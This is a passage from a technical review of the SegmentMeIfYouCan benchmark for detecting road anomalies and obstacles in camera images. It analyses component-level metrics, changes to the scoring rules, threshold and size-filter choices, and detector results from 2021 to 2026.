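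sIoU still keeps a detector from filling in wide gaps. Suppose two dogs of 100 pixels each stand apart, with 300 pixels of free road between them, and one prediction of 500 pixels covers everything. Each dog then has an sIoU of 100/400, or 0.25. This is not above the lowest threshold, so both count as missed. A detector therefore has to leave free road unmarked if the gap is wide, and it may be wide enough to drive through.

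The main objection is that a car also needs to predict where things will go. To estimate a dog's speed, the car's software has to recognise the same dog in successive images. If two dogs walk away from each other at the same speed, the centre of a region that covers both stays still, and a tracker that follows only this region might detect no movement. A planner would need separate information about each dog.

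This objection matters little in the obstacle track, because lost cargo mostly lies still. It is a real limitation in the anomaly track, where two thirds of the images contain animals. The benchmark could not have tested tracking anyway, because it uses single images and has no labels for individual objects. *OoDIS* later added such labels to existing anomaly datasets and scored each object separately.

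### Merged predictions can still lower the score

Chan and colleagues say that their component-level measure does not penalise predictions that cover several objects. For two close objects this is nearly true, but it is less true for larger groups. Suppose $n$ true components of $a$ pixels each share one prediction that covers them all completely and has $g$ wrong pixels as well. Then

$$\text{sIoU} = \frac{a}{a + g}, \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{n a}{n a + g}$$

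The sIoU formula removes the other components from the union but keeps all the wrong pixels, including those at the far end of the group. Each component's score therefore falls as the total number of wrong pixels grows.

If ten sheep of 100 pixels each stand in a row, and a detector flags all of them plus the nine 20-pixel gaps between them, the prediction has 180 wrong pixels and each sheep has an sIoU of 100/280, or 0.36. At $\tau = 0.5$, all ten sheep count as missed and the F1 score is 0, although the detector flagged every sheep completely and 85% of the flagged pixels are correct. If the 180 wrong pixels instead formed a separate 18-pixel border around each sheep, each sheep would have an sIoU of 100/118, or 0.85, and the F1 score would be 1.

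A small object next to a large one has the same problem. In one example, a 100-pixel box stands beside the 50,000-pixel horse, and a single prediction covers both, plus 500 wrong pixels around the horse's outline. The horse has an sIoU of 0.99, but the box has only 0.17 and counts as missed because the prediction was slightly too loose around the horse.

Such cases are probably uncommon in the obstacle track, which has about 1.2 components per image. They could matter more in the anomaly track, where some images show herds.

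### How the false-positive rule changed during 2021

The first version of the benchmark, from April 2021, used sIoU for both kinds of error. Chan and colleagues calculated it for predicted components as well as true ones, and counted a predicted component as a false positive if its sIoU was $\tau$ or lower. By November they had replaced sIoU with PPV for predicted components but kept the rule for true components.

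The two rules differ when a detector finds only part of an object. Suppose a cow covers 10,000 pixels and the detector flags a patch of 1,000 pixels, all of them on the cow. The cow has an sIoU of 0.1, so it counts as missed under both rules. Under the April rule, the patch also had an sIoU of 0.1, because the cow's other 9,000 pixels were part of the union, so it counted as a false positive. The November rule uses the patch's PPV instead, which is 1 because every flagged pixel is on the cow, so the patch is not an error.

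The April rule thus counted one mistake twice. If the detector also finds a second animal perfectly, its F1 score at any of the eleven thresholds is

$$\text{April: } \frac{2}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.50, \qquad \text{November: } \frac{2}{2 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The April rule could even produce false positives on an animal that the detector had found. If the detector flags 8,500 pixels of the cow's body and, separately, 500 pixels of a leg, the cow has an sIoU of 0.9 and counts as found. But when scoring the leg, the April rule left the body piece out of the union, so the leg's sIoU was 500/1,500, or 0.33, and this correct piece counted as a false positive at nine of the eleven thresholds.

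The November rule still counts some mistakes twice. If a detector draws a 1,000-pixel region around a 100-pixel box, the box has an sIoU of 0.1 and the prediction has a PPV of 0.1, so the result counts as both a miss and a false positive. This is easier to defend than the April rule, because the detector has both failed to locate the box properly and flagged 900 pixels of free road.

The table shows how much the change helped, giving the published mean component F1 for each version and the false positives and misses at $\tau = 0.5$.

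| Detector and track | Mean F1, April | Mean F1, November | False positives, April → November | Misses, April → November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy, anomaly | 29.0% | 34.5% | 572 → 421 | 113 → 115 |
| Maximized entropy, obstacle | 48.5% | 54.2% | 250 → 158 | 177 → 177 |
| Road inpainting, obstacle | 10.1% | 40.2% | 5,488 → 586 | 59 → 131 |

The second row shows the effect of the new rule most clearly. In the obstacle track, maximized entropy has the same pixel-level scores and number of misses in both versions, so the new rule probably accounts for the whole 5.7-point gain. The anomaly track shows a similar gain of 5.5 points, but its labels changed slightly between the versions, from 259 true components to 262.

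Road inpainting's jump from 10.1% to 40.2% does not measure the effect of the new rule, because the detector's outputs must also have changed between the two versions. The rule affects only false positives, yet the detector's misses more than doubled and its AuPRC fell from 55.8% to 52.6%.

The change hardly affected the ranking in the anomaly track. All nine detectors that appear in both versions scored higher in November, and their order stayed the same except that the new scores broke a tie between two of the weaker ones. However, scores from the two versions are not comparable. A team that compared its new result with the April figure for maximized entropy could report a five-point improvement that came only from the change in scoring.

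The April paper also contained an error in the sIoU formula. It subtracted the number of pixels in all other true components from the union, including components that the prediction did not touch. If the two-component example had a third true component of 1,000 pixels elsewhere, the denominator would be 220 − 1,100, which is negative. The November formula subtracts only pixels that are in the union. The mistake was probably in the text, not the calculations, since both versions give maximized entropy an average sIoU of 47.9% on the obstacle track.

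### A threshold chosen with the hidden labels

If a team submits only anomaly scores, the benchmark makes the mask by flagging every pixel that scores above the default threshold $\delta^*$, the one with the highest pixel-level F1 score on the test set. This threshold is separate from $\tau$, which sets how much overlap is enough.

By default, the benchmark uses each detector's best pixel-level threshold, so rankings don't depend on how well each team picks one. A single fixed threshold wouldn't work for every detector because anomaly scores have no common scale, and a value that suits one detector would ruin another's results.

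But a carmaker could not use $\delta^*$, because it depends on the hidden test labels. The carmaker would have to choose a threshold on other images and hope that it still works on wet asphalt or snow. The component scores in the 2021 paper therefore reflect better thresholds than the detectors could have had in practice. The size of this advantage is unknown and may differ between detectors. A detector whose scores rise on every unfamiliar road surface would probably lose more from a fixed threshold than one whose scores are stable.

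Chan and colleagues tested whether the best threshold for pixels, $\delta^*$, is also a good one for components. They varied $\delta$ for six detectors and calculated the mean component F1 at each value. For most detectors, the score at $\delta^*$ was close to the best possible. Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much a network's predictions vary when parts of it are randomly switched off, reached its best score at $\delta^*$ in the anomaly track. SynBoost and the void classifier did so in the obstacle track.

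The largest gap in the anomaly track was 2.8 points, for maximized entropy. In the obstacle track it was 4.1 points, for maximum softmax, whose best threshold was 0.30 away from $\delta^*$. Chan and colleagues conclude that the default is a legitimate choice. This seems fair for maximized entropy, since 2.8 points are about 8% of its score. But maximum softmax scores only 6.9% in the obstacle track, so another 4.1 points would raise its score by more than half.

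Both gaps are also identical in the April and November papers, although the rule for false positives changed in between and nearly all the scores changed with it. The study's results may therefore still be based on the April rule, and the gaps could be larger or smaller under the current one.

The study compares two thresholds that were both chosen using the test labels, so it does not show how a detector would perform with a threshold chosen beforehand. The organisers could have tested this by taking the threshold from the labelled sample images, although these are few and not representative.

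Chan and colleagues stress that the default is optional and encourage teams to submit their own masks, made with more sophisticated methods. A team could, for example, fill holes in a region, smooth its edges or use a different threshold in each image. It could also test a complete system, including a threshold it fixed in advance, but it would be competing with detectors whose thresholds came from the test labels. Unless the team has a better way of making masks, it would probably score higher with the default.

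Later research has continued to use thresholds of this kind. *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for producing good masks of unknown objects. For a visual comparison, it creates masks for two earlier detectors by applying an optimal threshold to their anomaly scores. This favours the earlier detectors, but the pictures do not show how their masks would look with a threshold chosen in advance.

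### The filter for small predictions

Applying a threshold to a score map usually leaves specks, small groups of pixels that happen to score above the threshold. These specks hardly affect pixel-level measures, but at component level each one on the road is a complete false positive. The default method therefore deletes predicted components smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly track (about 22 by 22) and 50 pixels in the obstacle track (about 7 by 7).

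Chan and colleagues write that they based these sizes on the smallest true components, but they report that the smallest true component has 122 pixels in the anomaly track and 18 in the obstacle track. The filter would remove even a perfect prediction of either one.

A larger prediction would survive, but it would fit the component badly. If a true component has $s$ pixels and the filter requires at least $m$, with $m$ larger than $s$, the highest possible sIoU is

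$$\text{sIoU}_{\max} = \frac{s}{m}$$

This limit does not account for void pixels or predictions that also cover another true component. For the smallest anomaly, the limit is 122/500, or 0.24, below the lowest $\tau$, so no detector that uses the default method can find it. For the smallest obstacle, the limit is 18/50, or 0.36, so it can count as found at three of the eleven thresholds. To count at all eleven, an anomaly needs more than 375 pixels and an obstacle at least 38.

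In the invented scene with the horse and the boxes, the anomaly track's filter would delete all five predictions from the detector that finds only the boxes, reducing that detector's F1 score from 0.91 to 0. Component-level measures exist largely because pixel-level ones give too little weight to small anomalies, and the filter partly reintroduces that problem.

In the obstacle track, at least, the filter seems to remove few correct detections. Chan and colleagues also published results without the filter. The table shows the mean component F1 and the number of false positives at $\tau = 0.5$.

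| Detector and track | Mean F1 with filter | Mean F1 without | False positives with filter | False positives without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy, obstacle | 54.2% | 30.3% | 158 | 758 |
| SynBoost, obstacle | 40.4% | 19.2% | 363 | 1,432 |
| Road inpainting, obstacle | 40.2% | 9.3% | 586 | 4,789 |
| Maximized entropy, anomaly | 34.5% | 34.4% | 421 | 421 |
| SynBoost, anomaly | 11.5% | 11.2% | 1,114 | 1,129 |

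In the obstacle track, the filter removes 600 false components from the maximized entropy method's output, or about two per image, and the number of misses stays at 177. Without the filter, the method's mean component F1 falls by almost half. Road inpainting is level with SynBoost when the filter is on, but its score falls by more than half without it.

Deleting the specks can also change the order of the detectors. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the filtered version of the older dataset, road inpainting leads with 56.9%, followed by maximized entropy with 55.0% and SynBoost with 53.0%. With the specks left in, SynBoost leads with 47.7%, followed by maximized entropy with 32.7% and road inpainting with 25.2%.

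Deleting specks is reasonable in itself, and software in a car would probably do something similar, such as ignoring a patch that appears in only one frame. But a distant obstacle can also look like a speck, and a fast car needs to detect it early. The right minimum size depends on the camera, the distance and the speed, whereas the benchmark's sizes are based on knowledge of the test labels. Chan and colleagues say they disclosed the sizes for this reason, and they recommend the filter to teams that have no better method.

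#### Doubts about the unfiltered anomaly results

The filter seems to make almost no difference in the anomaly track, which is surprising because its minimum size there is ten times larger. Four of the ten detectors have the same number of false positives at $\tau = 0.5$ with and without it. That would mean none of the four produced a false component smaller than 500 pixels in 100 images.

Three others have slightly fewer false positives without the filter. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, goes from 1,478 to 1,464. This cannot happen if the masks are otherwise the same, because switching off the filter only adds predicted components, and the PPV of a component does not depend on the others.

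The remaining figures also suggest a mistake. Without the filter, an ensemble, which compares the predictions of several networks, goes from 1,511 false positives to more than 1.5 million. Maximum softmax goes from 199 to 23,134 on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, but from 714 to 713 in the anomaly track. The most likely explanation is that a filter was still active for most of the "unfiltered" anomaly results. If so, those results do not show that the filter is harmless or unnecessary in that track.

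The obstacle results look more plausible, but the void classifier has 350 false positives with the filter and 123 without it, which should also be impossible. Entrants can investigate this on the labelled sample images, using the evaluation code in SegmentMeIfYouCan's public repository, road-anomaly-benchmark.

The filter may also partly explain road inpainting's poor result in April. Its 10.1% and 5,488 false positives resemble the November result without the filter, 9.3% and 4,789, so the April masks may still have contained the specks. That would not explain the change in its pixel-level scores, so the detector itself had probably changed too.

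### Agreement with the pixel-level scores

Component-level scoring would add little if it always ranked detectors the same way as pixel-level scoring. Laskar and colleagues compared the two on their own dataset of Indian roads. They fitted a straight line to the detectors' average precision and component F1, which gave an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 0.84 on one part of the dataset and 0.86 on the other. They suggest that the scores agree so well because the anomalies in their dataset vary widely in size.

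The detectors in the November 2021 paper show the same pattern. The $R^2$ between AuPRC and mean component F1 is 0.90 across the ten in the anomaly track and 0.92 across the eleven in the obstacle track. This is not very surprising, because the default masks come from the same anomaly scores as the AuPRC, with a threshold chosen for pixel-level performance, and a detector that separates objects clearly from the road should do well on both measures.

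AuPRC and mean component F1 correlate strongly across all detectors, but they can still differ in how they compare two of them. In the obstacle track, SynBoost has an AuPRC of 70.3% and road inpainting 52.6%, but their mean component F1 scores are almost equal, at 40.4% and 40.2%. The F1 scores are close because road inpainting misses fewer obstacles than SynBoost (131 against 185 at $\tau = 0.5$) but has more false positives (586 against 363). Someone choosing between the two detectors would want to know this, and could not learn it from the AuPRC.

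The counts also help explain weak results. Learned embedding density has an AuPRC of 0.8% in the obstacle track, which shows little about how it fails. At the lowest overlap threshold, it finds 243 of the 388 obstacles, far more than the 102 found by image resynthesis. But it also reports 10,972 false obstacles, an average of about 34 per image.

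## Results on the two tracks from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, the best detector had an AuPRC of about 85% on both tracks. By July 2026, the best AuPRC had reached 96.6% on the anomaly track and 95.3% on the obstacle track. Mean component F1, which scores the detection of whole regions, has also risen but remains lower. The highest values among the detectors covered here are 63.6% for anomalies and 78.4% for obstacles.

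### The first eleven detectors

Chan and colleagues ran the first experiment themselves, with ten detectors on the anomaly track and the same ten plus road inpainting on the obstacle track. The detectors work in four ways:

- Maximum softmax, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector come from image classification. ODIN works like maximum softmax, but first alters the image slightly to raise the network's highest probability and divides the raw numbers by a constant. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from the average for the nearest class.
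- Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble make several predictions for each pixel and measure how much they differ.
- Learned embedding density, the void classifier and maximized entropy learn what is normal, what is unknown, or both.
- Image resynthesis, SynBoost and road inpainting compare the photograph with a reconstructed version.

The table gives their scores in percent.

| Detector | Anomaly AuPRC | Anomaly mean F1 | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle mean F1 |
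|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Learned embedding density | 37.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | not tested | 52.6 | 40.2 |
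| SynBoost | 56.4 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 |

Random guessing would give an AuPRC of about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track. The ensemble's 17.7% on the anomaly track is therefore barely better than chance, while maximum softmax's lower score of 15.7% on the obstacle track is about 50 times chance.

Maximized entropy led on both tracks. It starts from an ordinary Cityscapes network and retrains it briefly on two kinds of image, minimising

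$$(1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{in}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{out}}$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the usual classification error on Cityscapes images. $L_{\text{out}}$ is the average of $-\log p_c$ over all 19 classes, computed on COCO images that show none of those classes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. $L_{\text{out}}$ is smallest when every class has the same probability, so the network learns to be undecided about unfamiliar things. The anomaly score is the entropy of the probabilities:

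$$s_z(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(z) \log p_c(z)$$

If all 19 classes are equally likely, the entropy is 2.94. If the network gives a horse pixel a 96% probability of being "person", the entropy is about 0.3. The retraining is meant to raise the entropy of such pixels towards 2.94.

Even this detector did much worse on regions than on pixels. On the anomaly track, its best pixel-level F1 was 77.4%, but its mean component F1 was 34.5%. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, it produced about four false regions per image on the anomaly track and about one for every two images on the obstacle track.

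### The effect of networks and training data

The scores in the 2021 table reflect differences in segmentation networks and training data as well as detection methods. Maximum softmax, ODIN, Mahalanobis and SynBoost used a network that scored 90.3% on ordinary Cityscapes segmentation. Monte Carlo dropout, the void classifier and learned embedding density used one that scored 80.3%. Some of the detectors were also trained on out-of-distribution (OoD) data.

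Maximum softmax and maximized entropy are easier to compare because both used the same network design. But maximized entropy also used a different formula for the anomaly score, so its lead does not come from the COCO training alone.

Shoeb and colleagues later separated the effects of the two changes. They used entropy as the anomaly score for one network, built on the pretrained image model DINOv2, before and after further training on COCO. The training raised mean component F1 on the obstacle track from 15.0% to 38.9% and AuPRC on LostAndFound-NoKnown from 36.9% to 85.4%. It lowered the network's score on ordinary segmentation by about 2 points.

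This is good evidence that OoD data can produce most of such a gain, but using OoD data does not guarantee one. The void classifier also trained on examples of unknown things, the void pixels of Cityscapes, and reached only 36.8% on the anomaly track.

Maximized entropy was also the fastest of the nine detectors that Chan and colleagues timed. It took 1.07 seconds per image on their graphics card, while the Mahalanobis detector took 63.6 seconds.

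### Different winners on older test sets

Chan and colleagues also ran the detectors on two older datasets, the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images for comparison with the anomaly track and LostAndFound-NoKnown for comparison with the obstacle track. The table shows AuPRC in percent.

| Detector | Anomaly track | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Obstacle track | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
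| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 55.0 |
| Learned embedding density | 37.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 61.7 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | not tested | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

SynBoost beat maximized entropy by about 21 points on the Fishyscapes images but lost to it by 29 on the anomaly track. SynBoost also leads on Fishyscapes in two other sets of measurements, though the margin varies. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 60.6% for SynBoost and 41.3% for maximized entropy, while *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.6% and 29.9%.

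The rest of the ranking changed as well. When detectors are ranked by AuPRC, the rank correlation is 0.44 between the anomaly track and the Fishyscapes images, and 0.67 between the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. A correlation of 1 would mean that two test sets order the detectors identically, and 0 that their orders are unrelated.

Chan and colleagues attribute part of this to the Lost and Found streets resembling those in Cityscapes, which helps detectors that look for features rare in Cityscapes. Learned embedding density, for example, scored 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but 0.8% on the obstacle track.

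PEBAL, a detector published in 2022, shows a similar problem with pasted objects. *OoDDINO* lists it at 92.1% on Fishyscapes Static, but it scored 49.1% on the anomaly track and 5.0% on the obstacle track. PEBAL trains on OoD data, and researchers often paste cut-out objects into street images for this kind of training. Shoeb and colleagues point out that Fishyscapes Static resembles such training images, so a high score there may not carry over to real objects.

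Chan and colleagues also tried eight detectors on the Small Obstacle dataset, and all of them did badly. SynBoost was the best, with an AuPRC of 12.5%, but it missed 1,009 of the 1,203 obstacles even at the lowest overlap threshold. The dataset was designed for a camera combined with lidar, and many obstacles are barely visible in the photographs, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a camera-only detector could do under better conditions.

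### Animals, vehicles and other objects

The anomaly track's average hides large differences between kinds of object. The table shows three detectors' results in percent. The F1 scores come from an older calculation that gives maximized entropy 28.7% overall instead of 34.5%, so they can only be compared with each other.

| Detector | AuPRC, animals | AuPRC, vehicles | AuPRC, other | Mean F1, animals | Mean F1, vehicles | Mean F1, other |
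|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 92.2 | 79.0 | 51.6 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| SynBoost | 54.7 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 21.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 51.4 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 6.1 | 12.9 |

Maximized entropy did best on animals, which also appear in its COCO training data. The other two detectors had similar AuPRC scores for animals and vehicles.

Chan and colleagues conclude that vehicles are the hardest category for detectors designed to find anomalies. The F1 scores support this, but all three detectors have a higher AuPRC on vehicles than on other objects. The detectors may find many vehicle pixels but outline the vehicles poorly and mark false regions.

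The low AuPRC for other objects is hard to interpret because only 11 images show them. If those objects are also smaller, random guessing would score lower on them too. Maximized entropy's FPR95 is nearly the same for vehicles (17.8%) and other objects (18.3%). This suggests that the AuPRC gap between 79.0% and 51.6% partly reflects how many anomalous pixels each group contains.

### Road surfaces and weather

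On the obstacle track, the road surface affected scores at least as much as the choice of detector. The table gives AuPRC in percent. The last two rows cover separate images taken at night and in extreme weather, which do not count towards the main score.

| Scene | Maximized entropy | SynBoost | Road inpainting | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 98.6 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 65.8 |
| Dark asphalt with leaves | 96.9 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 46.7 |
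| Grey asphalt | 94.8 | 81.2 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| Brick | 93.9 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 83.6 |
| Cracked road | 77.1 | 46.1 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| Motorway | 64.3 | 53.8 | 83.1 | 61.2 |
| Sun on a wet road | 43.2 | 43.1 | 29.4 | 13.9 |
| All seven together | 85.1 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 20.9 |
| Night | 41.0 | 14.5 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
| Snowstorm | 30.5 | 46.4 | 55.3 | 21.2 |

Maximized entropy performed best overall, but road inpainting did better on the motorway, at night and in the snowstorm. Maximized entropy was almost perfect on the gravel images but did very poorly on those with sun on a wet road.

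The Mahalanobis detector scored 20.9% overall, although it scored higher on six of the seven surfaces. This can happen because the benchmark pools the pixels of all images into one ranking. Suppose a detector gives grey asphalt a score of 10, the obstacles on it 50, and a wet road 60. It separates the obstacles from the asphalt perfectly, but the wet road ranks above them. A car that uses one threshold everywhere would have the same problem, because any threshold low enough to detect those obstacles would also flag the wet road.

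Maximized entropy's overall score is close to 81.3%, its average over the seven surfaces. The scores it assigns to pixels therefore seem roughly comparable across different roads, which makes it easier to use with a fixed threshold.

### Small regions

To study the effect of size, Chan and colleagues sorted the true regions of each track into eight groups, from smallest to largest. For each group, they measured the average sIoU and the share of regions in which a detector flagged no pixels.

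Average sIoU was higher for larger regions on both tracks, and detectors often missed the smallest regions completely. This is worse than a poor outline, because a car's software would have no sign that anything was there. Part of the effect may come from the benchmark's filter, which deletes small predictions before counting. Some of the missed objects may therefore have had a weak response in the original score map.

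Maximized entropy also missed larger regions. At the lowest overlap threshold, 0.25, it missed 32% of all anomalies and 35% of all obstacles.

### Progress from 2022 to 2024

DenseHybrid (2022), which combines a model of normal data with training on OoD data, raised the AuPRC on the obstacle track to 87.1%. On the anomaly track, its AuPRC was 78.0%, below that of maximized entropy, but it reduced FPR95 from 15.0% to 9.8%.

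A larger improvement came in 2023, when several groups built detectors on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that does not classify each pixel separately. It predicts a set of masks and, for each mask, the probability that it shows each known class or nothing known. For a pixel $z$, the support for class $k$ is

$$q_k(z) = \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i(z)$$

where $m_i(z)$, between 0 and 1, states how strongly the pixel belongs to mask $i$, and $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the mask shows class $k$. RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this support into an anomaly score:

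$$s_z = -\sum_k \tanh\big(q_k(z)\big)$$

If one mask fully assigns a pixel to road, the support for road is 1 and the score is about −0.76. If no mask assigns the pixel to any known class, the score is close to 0, the highest possible value. Unlike softmax outputs, the 19 values of $q_k$ do not have to add up to one, so the network can give a horse low support for every known class.

RbA reached an AuPRC of 94.5% on anomalies and 95.1% on obstacles with OoD data, and 86.1% and 87.9% without it. The extra data clearly helped, but the new design alone roughly matched the best detector of 2021. Other detectors built on Mask2Former include Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO, which adds an output to learn unknown objects.

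F1 scores published at different times may not be directly comparable. Later papers list maximized entropy at 28.7% for anomalies and 48.5% for obstacles, while the November 2021 tables list 34.5% and 54.2%. The 48.5% matches the April 2021 paper, so the leaderboard may still count false positives by the April rule. The next table uses the lower figures because they are the fairer baseline for the later detectors. Scores are in percent, and a dash means no figure is available here.

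| Detector | Year | Anomaly AuPRC | Anomaly mean F1 | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 2021 | 85.5 | 28.7 | 85.1 | 48.5 |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | 78.0 | 31.1 | 87.1 | 50.7 |
| RbA, with OoD data | 2023 | 94.5 | 51.9 | 95.1 | 57.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | 88.7 | 48.6 | 93.3 | 69.8 |
| UNO | 2024 | 96.3 | – | 93.2 | 77.7 |

Some detectors have more than one published result. RbA, for example, has another set of AuPRC scores, 90.9% and 91.8%, probably from a different trained version.

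### ContMAV and conflicting rankings

In January 2024, the detector ContMAV led the anomaly track on three of the five measures but came sixth on another. Sodano, Magistri and colleagues built it with two branches (*Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, 2024). One learns a typical feature vector for each known class and measures how far a pixel is from all of them. The other learns to give known pixels long feature vectors and void pixels short ones. The anomaly score is the average of the two branches' scores.

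Sodano and colleagues apply the label "without OoD data" differently from Chan and colleagues. Sodano and colleagues give it to ContMAV because ContMAV trains only on Cityscapes, but ContMAV uses the void pixels as examples of the unknown. The void classifier does the same, and Chan and colleagues listed it as needing OoD data.

The table compares ContMAV with RbA and with Maskomaly, a 2023 detector that uses no OoD data. It gives the average sIoU over all true regions and the average PPV over all predicted regions, both in percent.

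| Detector | AuPRC | FPR95 (lower is better) | sIoU | PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContMAV | 90.2 | 3.8 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| RbA, with OoD data | 94.5 | 4.6 | 64.9 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| Maskomaly | 93.4 | 6.9 | 55.4 | 51.2 | 49.9 |

ContMAV ranked first on FPR95, PPV and mean F1, fourth on AuPRC and sixth on sIoU. It covered less of each anomaly than RbA did, but a smaller share of what it flagged was harmless, which put it almost 12 points ahead of RbA on mean F1.

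The pixel-level measures also ranked ContMAV and RbA differently. ContMAV made fewer errors at the threshold for 95% recall but must have made more at some other thresholds.

The obstacle track shows an even stronger conflict. Shoeb and colleagues compiled the results of 25 entries in March 2025. These are the six with the highest AuPRC:

| Detector | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
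| RbA | 95.1 | 57.4 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 43.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.2 | 68.2 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 77.7 |
| EAM | 92.9 | 75.6 |
| LR | 92.0 | 78.4 |

Ranking the six detectors by mean F1 almost reverses their order by AuPRC. UEM, which adds a separate anomaly module to an unchanged segmentation network, ranks second on AuPRC but has a lower F1 than maximized entropy. LR, which scores whole segments found by the general-purpose Segment Anything Model, has the lowest AuPRC and the highest F1. In 2021, the two measures mostly agreed because the detectors differed so much in quality. Among today's leaders, one can infer little from AuPRC about how well a detector finds separate objects.

 

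Scoring whole segments also has a drawback. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR has a mean F1 of 72.6%, the highest of the 16 detectors that Shoeb and colleagues list, but its FPR95 is 100%. This is probably because the Segment Anything Model outlines only what it is prompted to outline. If unprompted objects contain more than 5% of the obstacle pixels and get the lowest possible score, the detector must flag the entire road to reach 95% recall.

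### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, July 2026) compares recent detectors on the hidden test labels. Its own detector, also called LARAD, has the highest anomaly AuPRC. It was trained partly on more than 6,000 street images edited to move ordinary background objects onto the road. These images train the network to use an object's location as well as its appearance, since a traffic cone, for example, is harmless at the roadside but not in the lane. The table shows the paper's figures for the main recent detectors, in percent.

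| Detector | Anomaly AuPRC | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.33 | 1.98 | 93.20 | 0.20 |
| UEM | 95.58 | 4.70 | 94.38 | 0.10 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.92 | 4.90 | 95.29 | 0.07 |
| OoDDINO | 85.60 | 7.70 | 94.50 | 0.05 |
| PixOOD | 68.88 | 54.33 | 88.90 | 0.30 |
| LARAD | 96.59 | 2.51 | 90.61 | 0.07 |

A different detector leads in each column. LARAD has the highest anomaly AuPRC but ranks below four other detectors on obstacle AuPRC. MultiShiftSeg, which trains on generated images, leads on obstacles. OoDDINO, which refines its results with large pretrained models, has the fewest false positives on the road but is more than 10 points behind LARAD on anomaly AuPRC.

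PixOOD shows the largest gap between the tracks. It uses no OoD data and compares each small patch of an image with typical examples of the known classes. A test by de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, suggests that its problem lies outside the road. A small version of PixOOD had an average precision of 87.5% on Lost and Found when only the road area counted, but 0.2% when the whole image did, which is close to random guessing. The second figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Pinggera and colleagues labelled only the obstacles and the free road in Lost and Found, so the whole-image test treats any unknown object beside the road as normal.

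Methods still rank differently on older test sets. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Mu and colleagues report 93.6% for PixOOD and 77.8% for LARAD. They attribute LARAD's lower score to the many very small, isolated obstacles, which give it little context.

Component-level results are harder to find for these years, since Mu and colleagues give only pixel-level scores. VL-Anomaly, a detector by He and colleagues, has a reported mean F1 of 48.7% on anomalies and 70.1% on obstacles, but they do not make clear whether these figures come from the test images or the labelled samples. The scores that Yan and Elger published in July 2026 come from the labelled samples, so they do not belong in this comparison.

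### How much room is left

Shoeb and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the existing datasets had saturated. This is largely true for AuPRC. The best anomaly score rose by 0.26 points from UNO in 2024 to LARAD in 2026, and the best obstacle score rose by 0.17 points from RbA to MultiShiftSeg.

Differences this small may not mean much. The largest anomalous region has 883,319 pixels, or 3% to 7% of all anomalous pixels in the track, depending on how many images have the larger format. A slightly better or worse result on that object could reverse the order of LARAD and UNO.

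False positives at high recall have also become much rarer. Calculated from FPR95 and the published pixel shares, precision at 95% recall on anomalies is about 89% for UNO, compared with 52% for maximized entropy. On obstacles, it is about 85% for OoDDINO, compared with 27% for maximized entropy.

Mean component F1 has much more room for improvement. If a detector missed as many regions as it falsely reported, ContMAV's 63.6% would correspond to about 95 missed anomalies out of 262, plus 95 false regions. On the obstacle track, LR's 78.4% would correspond to 84 missed obstacles out of 388, plus 84 false regions.

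These figures may overstate the remaining errors somewhat. If the leaderboard uses the April rule for false positives, the same masks would score higher under the November rule, which raised maximized entropy's score by almost 6 points. The size filter also prevents detectors that use the default masks from getting a perfect score. But neither effect seems large enough to account for a gap of 22 to 36 points.

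## Later test sets and the weaknesses they addressed

Chan and colleagues warned in 2021 that people might mistake their benchmark for a safety guarantee. The best detectors now have pixel-level scores above 95% on it, which may make them look almost ready for use in cars. Researchers have since built new test sets that address some of its limits, and most detectors that lead on SegmentMeIfYouCan score far lower on at least one of them.

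### The limits that the organisers stated

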